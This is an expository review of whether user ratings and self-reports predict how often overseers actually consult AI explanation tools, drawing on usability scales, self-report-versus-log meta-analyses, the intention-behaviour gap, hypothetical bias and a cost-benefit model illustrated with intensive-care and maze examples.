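# User Ratings and Actual Use as Evidence for AI Explanation Tools

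## What ratings measure and what counts as use

An explanation tool is anything that shows a person why an AI system gave a particular output, or what is going on inside the system. Research on such tools is called explainable AI, or XAI, and it exists because many AI models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. The people who need explanations include overseers, who check a system's outputs and can accept, change or reject them. Developers often judge a tool by letting people try it and then collecting ratings, which are questionnaire answers about how useful or satisfying they found the explanations. Few researchers have directly tested whether ratings predict what overseers will do with the tool in their daily work.

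Suppose a hospital doctor decides which patients move to intensive care. Software reads each patient's record and recommends whether to admit them, with a button marked "Why?" beside the recommendation. Pressing it opens a panel showing the measurements that counted most, such as a fast pulse and falling blood pressure. The doctor can also ignore the button and decide from the recommendation and her own examination. Each patient for whom the button is available is an opportunity. Consultation means opening the explanation, or attending to it when she is free not to. The consultation rate is the share of opportunities at which she does so. If she sees forty patients in a week and opens the panel for six, her rate is 15%.

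The panel in this example is a feature attribution, which lists the inputs and scores how far each one pushed the output up or down. One common method, SHAP, takes its scores from the Shapley value in game theory. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) describe Shapley values as widely used to explain predictions in *Explainability in Focus*. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

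A heatmap colours the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) point out in *The XAI alignment problem* that viewers must do much of the interpretation themselves. A bright patch on a brain scan supports a high tumour grade only if the doctor can tell which feature of the tumour it marks and knows that this feature indicates a high grade.

Written reasons are sentences that argue for the output but need not describe how the model reached it. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, the AI researcher Peter Clark defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, regardless of how the model got there. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes between input and output) to detect whether that activity contains a particular piece of information.

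### How people rate explanations

The best-known questionnaire designed for rating AI explanations is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues presented in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so the scale is designed to measure a feeling. People fill it in after working with the system. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. One statement is that the explanation "is useful to my goals". According to the same article, people may feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The scale is still in use. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), all participants received a version with eight statements.

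Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in three ways. They asked 35 practitioners at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each draft statement was essential, and dropped one that many found confusing. Answers to the remaining statements were consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). Then eight volunteers rated explanations that experts had written to be good and others that the researchers had written to be bad. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few people it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. These checks bear on whether the scale measures satisfaction, but they leave open its predictive validity, meaning how well a score forecasts the later behaviour it is supposed to stand for.

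An older set of questions comes from research on office software. According to the technology acceptance model, summarised by Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) in *Technology Acceptance Model*, people accept a technology if they intend to use it, and they intend to use it if they find it useful and easy to use. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) wrote six items for usefulness, which Sauro reprints in *Measuring Usefulness*. For example, respondents rate on a seven-point scale how likely they are to find the product "useful in my job". All six items mention the job, which suits an employee who has had the software for months, but a volunteer in a trial has to imagine the job before answering.

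The System Usability Scale rates a whole system, not its explanations in particular. Brooke developed it in the 1980s at the computer maker Digital Equipment and recalls in *SUS* that each customer who came to the laboratory had only 25 to 30 minutes, including the briefing and questions. Respondents mark ten statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Each odd-numbered statement is favourable and scores the mark minus 1, while each even-numbered statement is unfavourable and scores 5 minus the mark. Multiplying the total, at most 40, by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Someone who marks every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 gets 3 points per statement, for a final score of 75. Brooke chose the 0 to 100 range for marketing reasons, wanting numbers that project managers would grasp quickly, but it leads readers to mistake the scores for percentages.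 A score of 70 is close to the average of 68.

The first of the ten statements, as given in the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), is "I think that I would like to use this system frequently." The answer probably reflects a general liking for the system more than any separate plan to come back to it, although the statement looks like a forecast of use. Brooke picked the ten from a pool of fifty partly because people's answers to them were strongly correlated, at 0.7 to 0.9 in absolute value. According to the database, a catalogue of questionnaires, the original publication reported no test of validity, including predictive validity. Later researchers did test the scale, and Brooke reports that its scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform their tasks.

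Most papers on explainable AI involve no users. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, included a human study. An earlier review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, cited in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), found human studies in 22%. The figures presumably differ because the two teams counted different papers as belonging to the field.

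When researchers involve people, they mostly ask for opinions. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers measured users' experience of explanations more often than any other aspect. Satisfaction and usefulness appeared in 82% of the articles that measured experience. Only four studies logged clicks on explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, also describes subjective measures as frequent, and the only objective measure of engagement it lists is the time people spent browsing the interface.

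### Consultation, influence, benefit and continued use

Someone encouraged by a high rating may be hoping for any of four outcomes: consultation (overseers will open the explanation), influence (it will change their decisions), benefit (their decisions will improve enough to justify the reading time), or continued use (they will still be opening it months later). Each of the first three can happen without the one after it.

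A doctor may open an AI tool's explanation panel, see the fast pulse and low blood pressure she had already noticed, and do what she was going to do anyway. A click log records that she consulted the explanation, even though it did not influence her. Zhang and colleagues complain that many studies group people's engagement with explanations and their task results together as "performance", although the two "often do not align".

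Jin and colleagues worry that explanations can influence people without helping them. When a person explains a decision, a plausible explanation is usually a sign that the decision is sound, and people judge machines the same way. But an AI system can give an equally plausible explanation for a wrong output, and a doctor or judge who finds it convincing may accept the error. If overseers follow the AI whenever its explanation sounds right, and it sounds right even when the AI is wrong, the pair can do no better than the AI alone. *The XAI alignment problem* is a position paper and reports no experiment, but there is some evidence that an explanation can influence people regardless of its content. Pias and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), found that even empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation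 did.

Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how the benefit of explanations can outlast their use. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to collect the most over a lifetime. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answers afterwards. One third saw nothing more. Another third also read "placebic" explanations, which restated familiar facts, for instance that the best age depends on the factors given. The rest read explanations that gave a usable reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then completed ten test scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

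The people who had read usable reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for those who had read nothing. Their lead over the placebic group was clear, but their lead over the group without explanations was statistically significant only in bonus money and fell just short in years. Nobody could consult the explanations at the point when they helped. People may stop consulting an explanation because it has already taught them the rule, so a falling consultation rate doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed.

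The ratings did not show this advantage. The two groups that received explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the AI agent that supplied them, so a developer who had only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the explanations that worked.

### Three meanings of "ratings predict use"

"Ratings predict use" can mean three things. It can mean that people who rate a tool higher use it more than people who rate it lower. It can mean that, of two tools, the one with the higher average rating gets more use. Or it can mean that a tool with a high average rating gets used often.

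Suppose doctors give explanation panel A an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 and panel B 3.5. On the wards, they open A for six patients in a hundred and B for three. The claim about tools holds, since the better-rated panel gets twice the use. The claim about frequency fails by most standards, since doctors leave A unopened for 94 patients in a hundred. These figures can't test the claim about people, which would require checking whether the doctors who gave A a 5 opened it more often than those who gave it a 4.

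To test the claim about people, a researcher needs each person's rating of a tool and a record of that person's later consultations. One tool and many people are enough. Davis's results come closest, with a correlation of 0.63 between usefulness scores and current use, but people reported their own use.

Testing whether better-rated tools are consulted more often requires an average rating and a consultation rate for each of many tools, from comparable overseers on comparable cases. Adding more people hardly helps, because ten thousand users of two tools still yield only one comparison between tools. Even if ratings and use were unrelated, the better-rated tool would be consulted more often half the time by chance.

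To support the claim about frequency, the researcher needs to count opportunities to consult the tool as well as actual consultations. If doctors opened the panel 600 times last month, that is frequent use for 800 patients but infrequent use for 10,000. A correlation between ratings and use cannot show how often people use the tool, because it stays the same if everyone's use falls by half.

Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the next. Shymanski and colleagues illustrate this, although they measured test performance rather than use. They also asked participants how much the explanations had helped them to understand and solve the scenarios. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), whichever explanation they had received. But the average rating did not reliably separate the usable explanations from the placebic ones.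 So a rating can be informative about the person who gives it and still be a poor guide to which tool to buy. A hospital choosing between two panels needs evidence for the claim about tools. If it relies on explanations as a safeguard against AI errors, it also needs evidence for the claim about frequency, because explanations can't help staff catch errors if nobody opens the panel.

### Optional explanations and live work

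In the pension experiment, the explanations appeared automatically after each answer. Many tools likewise keep the scores or heatmap always on screen, so there are no clicks to count. Everyone is shown the explanation, but it is hard to tell whether anyone looks at it without special equipment. In two of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers used an eye tracker to measure how long people looked at the explanation.

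When people must open an explanation to see it, researchers can record whether they do, as one study in the same review did. This record is limited, because a person can open a panel without reading it. Requiring a click also changes behaviour, because the overseer has to remember that the explanation exists, suspect that she will learn something from it, and take a few seconds to check. If she reads an explanation because it is already in front of her and rates it highly, her rating reflects what it was like to read, but doesn't show that she would choose to open it.

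The meaning of the ratings also depends on how the explanation is shown. Everyone in the trial can rate an explanation that is always on screen, but if it sits behind a button, only those who pressed the button can rate it, and they probably expected to find it useful. The average rating can then be high because people who weren't interested never opened the explanation.

Trials also differ from live work in their tasks and time pressure. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, adopts a ranking of evaluations by how closely they resemble real use. Tests with real people on real tasks rank highest, followed by tests with people on simplified tasks, then calculations that involve no people. In a popular simplified task, participants guess the model's output from its explanation, whereas the doctor has to notice when the output is wrong. The paper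 also cites work in which decision-makers short of time were less interested in explanations of the whole model and preferred less distracting information.

A trial usually gives participants time. The participant has set aside half an hour for a handful of cases, the tool is new to her, and she knows the researchers are interested in it. If she opens every panel, she may be curious or want to do the study properly. But a doctor on the ward has seen the panel many times and has other patients waiting.

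## Self-reports checked against logs and later behaviour

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have compared what people say about their use of technology with records of what they did. They studied phones, email, voice mail and office software, while psychologists did similar work on voting, diet and giving blood. None of these studies concerned AI explanations, but they test whether questionnaire answers can stand in for behaviour, as developers assume when they rely on ratings.

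Self-reports of use can be wrong about the past or the future. A doctor who says she opened the explanation panel "most days" last month may be misreporting what she did, and one who says after a trial that she would open it most days may be wrong about what she will do, even if she remembers the trial perfectly. A usefulness rating is not literally a report or forecast of use, but developers treat it as a forecast when they expect a well-rated tool to be popular.

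### Reports of past use

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of studies that had both asked people about their use of a digital medium and logged it. They registered their plan in advance, screened 12,132 search results and kept 47 research reports, which supplied 106 effect sizes. Of these, 66 were correlations between reported and logged amounts of use, mostly of phones, with a combined sample of 52,007. The other 40 compared logs with questionnaires about "problematic" use, such as excessive use.

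The pooled correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.42. For problematic use, it was 0.25.

A correlation of 0.38 means that people's reports account for about 14% of the variation in their logged use (0.38 squared). If reported and logged use both follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one who reports more use is the heavier user 62% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation), compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the same assumption, only about 42% of the people in the top quarter by reported use are also in the top quarter by logged use. Reports like these can reveal a tendency in a large group, but they are a poor way to identify the heaviest users.

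People were also bad at estimating amounts. Parry and colleagues compared a group's average report with its average log in 49 cases, and only three reports fell within 5% of the log. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low. Individual errors can cancel out in an average, so individuals presumably did worse than these figures suggest.

Self-reports can rank people correctly by how much they use a tool even when the reported amounts are far off. In one small study in the collection, 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes of use, while the logs recorded an average of 4, yet the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.87. A hospital with data like these could identify the doctors who used an explanation panel most and still overestimate its use by a factor of eighteen.

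The correlations varied much more between studies than chance would produce. Parry and colleagues tested whether the medium, the type of question, the population or the logging method explained the variation, and found no evidence that any of them did. The correlation for a new tool could therefore be well above or below the average of 0.38.

Logs can also be misleading, since some count a program running in the background as active use. *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* (Collopy, 1996) compared the reports of 401 managers and professionals with two logs of their computer use. They reported an average of 3.9 hours a day, while the log of interactive use showed 2.7 hours and the log of total connection time showed 4.0. Whether they overestimated their use therefore depends on what counts as use. A log of an explanation panel has the same problem if it counts time when the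 panel is open but the doctor is examining the patient.

Parry and colleagues attribute poor recall to the difficulty of remembering actions that are frequent, brief and mixed up with other activities. This applies to explanation panels at least as well as to phones, because staff open the panels often, for a few seconds at a time, during ward rounds. A hospital that wants to know how often its staff consulted the explanations last month should therefore count logged clicks rather than ask staff to remember.

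### Usefulness ratings and software use

Davis's correlation of 0.63 was based on self-reported use, and many studies followed. Turner and colleagues (2010), in *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, counted how many of 79 such studies found a link. People's intentions to use a system were likely to correlate with actual use, but their ratings of its usefulness and ease of use were less likely to.

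Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, gathered 75 data sets in which people had rated a system's usefulness on agree–disagree scales, and sorted them by their measure of use. The correlation between rated usefulness and use averaged 0.36, but it rose steadily as the measure of use became more like the usefulness questionnaire. The last column below applies the bell-curve formula to each correlation.

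| How researchers measured use | Example | Average correlation with rated usefulness | Chance that the higher rater of two is the heavier user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer log | Recorded time on the system | 0.16 | 55% |
| Number supplied by the user | "How many hours did you spend last week on this system?" | 0.29 | 59% |
| Frequency scale | "How often do you use this system?", from "not at all" to "very often" | 0.42 | 64% |
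| Agree–disagree scale | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 | 70% |

How use was measured accounted for 56% of the variation between studies. When use was measured with logs, the person who rated the software higher was the heavier user barely more often than chance would predict. That estimate comes from a dozen data sets at most, so its exact size is uncertain.

Ratings and reported use look more closely linked when both come from one questionnaire. Some people agree with most statements, others rarely give top marks, and these habits affect both answers, as does the person's mood that day. Someone who has just called a system useful may also feel inconsistent admitting that she rarely uses it, and a vague statement such as "I use the system regularly" leaves her room to agree.

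Suppose that people's opinions of a tool's usefulness are unrelated to how much they use it, but that 40% of the variation in each set of survey answers comes from respondents' habit of marking high or low on both. The two sets of answers will still correlate at 0.4. Researchers call this shared variation common method variance.

Sharma and colleagues compared separate studies, so those that used logs may have differed from the rest in other ways. Logs often cover a period before or after the questionnaire, which could weaken the correlation. When they left out the log studies, the remaining measures kept the same order, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They also estimated that the correlation would be 0.01 with no shared method. That estimate extrapolates beyond the data and is sensitive to measurement error, so the 0.16 observed with logs is more reliable.

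Stronger evidence comes from measuring the same people's use both by self-report and by computer log. Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995) did this for voice mail in *Measuring System Usage*. Reported and recorded use were not strongly related. People's beliefs about the system were related to their reported use, but distinctly more weakly to their recorded use. Straub and colleagues added that other explanations could leave the technology acceptance model intact. Logs can also be noisy, which lowers correlations, although statisticians have ways to correct for this.

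Most such surveys also ask about usefulness and use at the same time, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the opinion came first. People who already use a program a lot may come to find it useful. Szajna (1996), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, avoided this problem by asking people how useful and easy to use they found an email system and whether they intended to use it, then measuring their actual use 15 weeks later. Szajna concluded that the model was valuable for predicting intentions, that adding people's experience with the system might improve it considerably, and that reported use may be a poor substitute for actual use.

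Szajna collected opinions early and recorded behaviour later, which is close to what a test of explanation ratings needs. The results may apply less well to explanation tools, because an email system is a main tool of office work while an explanation panel is an optional extra beside a recommendation. The problem of the shared questionnaire still applies. If a trial asks participants to agree or disagree that an explanation tool was useful and that they would use it, the two answers will match closely whether or not anyone opens the tool again.

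### Intentions and later acts

Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, adopt a definition of an intention as an instruction people give themselves to do something or reach a goal. Researchers usually measure intentions with statements such as "I intend to do X", which makes them a more direct forecast of behaviour than usefulness ratings.

Intentions predict behaviour fairly well by the standards of psychology. MeasuringU's *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?* reports an average correlation of 0.53, from a 2002 review in which Sheeran combined several earlier meta-analyses. At that level, if two people are compared, the one with the stronger intention does more about 68% of the time. However, the US National Cancer Institute reports that intentions leave 70% to 80% of the variation in health behaviour unexplained, and that stable intentions predict behaviour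 better than changing ones.

Sheeran and Webb (2016) found in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people act on their intentions about half the time, according to Wikiversity's *Intention-behaviour gap* (2019). In Sheeran's 2002 review, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. If explanation tools follow the same pattern, an overseer who says she won't consult the explanations is probably right, but one who says she will is much less reliable.

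These correlations may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour, since people who already exercise tend to intend to exercise. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Webb and Sheeran therefore pooled 47 experiments designed to change people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. A developer who persuades doctors to want to use explanations should likewise expect a smaller change in how much they use them.

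Results for software are similar. *The intention–behaviour gap in technology usage* (Bhattacherjee and Sanford) cites a 1989 study in which business students' intentions explained 40% of the variation in their later use of a word processor. In other studies it cites, intention and people's sense of control over their use together explained 34% to 36%. Wu and Du (2012), in *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs*, found that intention correlated less with actual use than with the other measures of use they compared. They concluded that intention is not a good substitute for use.

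Bhattacherjee and Sanford studied why some people follow through on their intention to use a system and others don't. They surveyed staff at the city hall in Lviv, Ukraine, about a document management system and followed them over time. Intentions predicted use better among employees who found the system relevant to their own work and who knew more about related software. Two people can give a tool the same top rating, one after thinking carefully about her work and the other because a colleague recommended it, and the second person's opinion may fade within days. A trial volunteer who will never check AI decisions for a living has little reason to form a lasting opinion, which is a reason to collect ratings from overseers themselves.

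Intentions also matter less once an activity becomes routine. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, combined earlier studies of past and future behaviour and ran one of their own. Their results indicate that people rely on conscious intentions when an activity is new or its circumstances are unstable, while habit can guide well-practised behaviour in a stable setting. A doctor may open the explanation panel deliberately in her first week, but after several hundred patients her habit could be to read the recommendation and move on. A rating from her first hour with the tool is weak evidence of which habit she will form.

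### Asking about the same act

Answers predict behaviour better when the question is about the behaviour itself. Ajzen and Fishbein argued in a 1977 review that an attitude and an act should match in four respects: the action, its target, the setting and the time. Many early studies lacked this match and found weak links between attitudes and behaviour. In one from 1937, cited by Bhattacherjee and Sanford, students' attitudes towards cheating correlated at 0.02 with whether they cheated.

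Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked married women increasingly specific questions about their attitudes to birth control, then checked two years later whether they had used the contraceptive pill. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated at 0.08 with use. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using the pill, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it during the next two years. Nearly all of the gain came from naming the pill and then asking about using it, while adding the time period raised the correlation by only 0.04.

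The usual questions about AI explanations are a poor match for the act of consulting one. "The explanation is useful to my goals" describes the explanation but does not specify an action, setting or time. A closer match would be: "On your next ten night shifts, when the software recommends against admitting a patient you are worried about, how often will you open the explanation?" The answer would still be a forecast, with the same weaknesses as any stated intention, but it would concern the behaviour the hospital cares about.

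### Why answers and behaviour differ

People rarely remember exactly how many times they did something. They may recall a few occasions, or think of a typical day and multiply, so their answers reflect what they believe about themselves. This process, known as reconstruction, can make reports of past consultation too high or too low, as the even split in Parry and colleagues' data suggests. It probably matters less for a usefulness rating given minutes after a trial. If a user mainly remembers one striking case, the rating will rise if the explanation exposed an error in that case and fall if it was nonsense.

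People also give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability. Bhattacherjee and Sanford suggest that employees may report favourable intentions because they don't want to seem at odds with the manager who is promoting a new system. An overseer whose job is to check the AI has another reason, because admitting that she ignores the explanations sounds careless. Her ratings, reports and forecasts are all likely to be too high. The bias could make them too low in a profession whose members pride themselves on independent judgement, where a senior doctor may not want to admit that software helped her.

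Some participants tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Dell and colleagues (2012) measured this in *"Yours is Better!"* by interviewing 450 people in Bangalore, India, about pairs of technologies. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. The factor rose to five when the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator. An explanation tool tested by its own developers is therefore likely to get inflated ratings. Comparing it with a rival tool doesn't remove the bias if participants can guess which one the developers made.

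Even honest participants may not know what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would.

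Critics thought this went too far. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that many of the experiments asked people about effects visible only by comparing groups, although each participant had been in just one group. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, and make errors mainly when asked later or about things they never attended to. On their account, an overseer who thinks aloud while deciding gives a more accurate report than one who fills in a questionnaire afterwards.

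If people have poor access to their own reasons, their ratings of an explanation could be too high or too low. A doctor may credit an explanation that lists a fast pulse and low blood pressure because it looks like a plausible cause of her decision, even if she had already made up her mind. She may also give no credit to an explanation that taught her something without her noticing. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, the people who had learned the most from explanations were hardly more satisfied than those who had read empty ones.

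People also tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because people had noticed gaps in their understanding while trying to write the explanations. The illusion was weaker for facts and procedures, such as how to cook a dish, than for devices.

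Participants usually fill in a usefulness questionnaire before anyone has asked them to explain or predict what the AI does. If reading a list of feature scores makes them feel that they understand the system, they will rate the list too highly. The same feeling may later reduce their use of the tool, since a doctor who believes she already knows how the software reaches its recommendations has little reason to open the explanation panel. Asking participants to predict the AI's output on a few new cases before they rate the tool would reveal some of this overconfidence.

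Even without flattery or false belief, people can overestimate how often they will consult a tool, because a trial lacks the time pressure of a ward. Economists find a similar difference, called hypothetical bias, between what people say they would pay and what they do pay.

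## Stated and revealed demand for explanations

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose when the choice takes time or money. A doctor who tells a researcher that she wants to see the reasons behind every intensive-care recommendation is stating a preference. If she then opens the explanation panel for six of her forty patients, her behaviour suggests a weaker preference. A usefulness rating is a loose kind of stated preference, because she gives it without being told how much time or money the explanations would take and without committing to use them.

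People's stated concern about privacy also differs from their behaviour. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who could each claim $100 in bitcoin. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some a free pizza in return. The offer made students more willing to give genuine addresses, including those who had said they cared about privacy.

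The same experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about revealed preferences. The students had to pick a digital wallet for their bitcoin, and some wallets protected their privacy better than others. The order of the wallets on the screen affected which one students picked, often against their stated wishes. Presumably nobody cares whether their wallet is listed first, so a student who picked the first one may just have wanted to avoid reading about the others. Her choice is weak evidence of how much she values privacy, and the survey may be the better guide.

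A choice reveals a preference only if the person noticed the alternatives, understood them and could reach them easily. A doctor who never opens the explanation panel may have missed the "Why?" button, or the software may hide it by default. In a click log, she looks the same as a colleague who knows the panel well and thinks it worthless. The two doctors are equally worrying for a hospital that counts on explanations to catch AI errors, because neither reads the explanations. But making the button easier to find could help only the first doctor, since the second already knows the panel and would need it to be more useful.

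### How much people overstate

Economists care about hypothetical bias largely because they use surveys to value things that nobody buys, such as an unpolluted coastline. According to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), interest grew after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to work out what the damage was worth. To measure the bias, researchers compare what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real.

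Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary a lot. In 2001, List and Gallet combined 29 studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) reanalyzed those data and found that some of the conclusions depended on a few extreme values. In one study, the hypothetical amounts were more than 25 times the real ones, but the study used different procedures to obtain the two, so the ratio may reflect more than hypothetical bias.

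Murphy and colleagues then collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies, all of which had used the same procedure to measure hypothetical and real payments. The average ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third. In the published version, they also found that the ratio rose with the amount. Their simplest equation predicts that people who say they would pay $7.18 will pay $3.89, and that people who say $26.55 will pay $10.24.

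Later reviews also differ on the size of the bias. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, combined 131 studies and found that people said they would pay about twice what they did pay. Hu told Crane that even this could be too low, because the "real" purchases mostly took place in experiments, where people may know that someone is watching. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average bias of only 21% across 77 studies. The bias may disappear when people say how much they would accept to give something up. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021), people asked for similar amounts for a container of honey whether or not the sale was real.

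Researchers can't use these ratios to correct a usefulness rating, because a score of 4.5 out of 5 is not a sum of money and halving it would be meaningless. The studies support a weaker conclusion, that people tend to claim more demand for a thing when they don't have to pay for it. Participants in a trial of an explanation tool seldom have to pay for it or give up extra time to use it, since the researchers have already booked their half hour.

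Economists have tested several remedies. In "cheap talk", the researcher warns people before they answer that survey respondents often overstate what they would pay, and asks them not to. In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks people how sure they are of their answers and can then discount the hesitant ones. Researchers can also make the answers consequential, so that people believe their answers could affect a real decision. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, cheap talk reduced the gap by 41%, consequential answers by 95%, and certainty follow-ups by 99%.

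The last two figures, which suggest that the bias almost disappears, are averages over studies that differ in many ways. Penn and Hu (2023) found in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* that certainty questions can overcorrect, leaving an estimate below what people really pay. Penn and Hu (2019) reported in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* that cheap talk works better when the initial bias is large, which may be why some earlier researchers thought it had no effect.

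Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists consider a yes-or-no question a fair test of what people want when the survey could influence the outcome and everyone would have to pay if the proposal passed. A hospital could imitate this by letting a ward's staff vote on whether to buy an explanation panel out of the ward's budget. Staff who gave the panel 4 out of 5 in a trial out of politeness would then have a reason to vote against it.

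But the vote would show only whether staff want the panel available. A doctor may sincerely want it for the occasional baffling recommendation and leave it closed the rest of the time. To predict how often she will open it, we have to consider what she gains each time she reads it.

### When an explanation is worth reading

Suppose the doctor has seen the AI's recommendation and is about to decide. Let q be the chance that reading the explanation will turn a wrong decision into a right one, G the value of that correction, and c the cost of reading. On average, reading gains her q × G, so she should consult the explanation when

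q × G > c.

Suppose reading takes twenty seconds of a doctor's time at $60 an hour, or about $0.33, and correcting an error is worth $20. (Real errors in intensive care cost far more, but small numbers make the trade-off easier to see.) The doctor should read whenever q exceeds 0.33/20, or 1.65%.

When the AI agrees with her own judgment, she is probably right and an explanation is unlikely to change her mind, so suppose q is 1%. Reading the explanation then gains her $0.20 on average and costs $0.33, so she skips it. When the AI disagrees, one of them must be wrong, so suppose q is 10%. Reading now gains her $2.00 on average and still costs $0.33, so she reads it. If they disagree in 10% of cases, she opens the explanation 10% of the time.

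Over 1,000 patients, she reads 100 explanations, which costs $33, and corrects ten errors, which saves $200, so the net benefit is $167. If a manager made her read all 1,000, she would correct nineteen errors and save $380, but the reading would cost $330 and the net benefit would fall to $50. So a tool can deserve a high rating even if she consults it for only 10% of patients, and consulting it more often would make it less valuable. A trial participant who tries the tool on a few cases where the AI is wrong may accurately give it a high rating, but her rating doesn't measure how rare such cases are on the ward.

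The consultation rate depends heavily on the stakes. If a corrected error is worth $40, the threshold falls to about 0.83%, and the doctor should read every explanation, including those for cases where she and the AI agree. The jump from 10% to 100% is abrupt because the example has only two kinds of case. On a real ward, q would vary from patient to patient, and the rate would rise more gradually.

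The model also implies that explanations are a weak safeguard against errors the doctor and the AI share. In the example, nine of the nineteen errors that explanations could correct occur when the two agree, and the doctor never opens the explanations in those cases. Skipping them is sensible if each error costs $20, but it would be a bad policy if some of those nine patients died.

The formula omits the chance that an explanation will lead someone to abandon a correct decision, which a fuller version would subtract from q. The doctor must also guess q before she reads the explanation, and her guess may be poor. Finally, c and G may fall on different people. The doctor spends the twenty seconds, while most of the benefit goes to the patient and the hospital, so she may read less than the hospital would like even if she calculates perfectly.

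### Mazes with a fallible assistant

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar model in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong). Some researchers blamed fixed habits of thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to check them.

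They ran five studies with 731 people recruited online. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of the right one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time. In the main form of explanation, a highlighted line traced the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The first study varied task difficulty. On small mazes, 10 squares by 10, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without the highlighted route. The same was true at 25 by 25, although the researchers had expected the explanation to help there. At 50 by 50, the explanation reduced overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis people were also more accurate. In the model, q is low for small mazes because a person can catch the AI's mistake without help. In a large maze she would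 probably miss it, so there are more errors for the explanation to correct.

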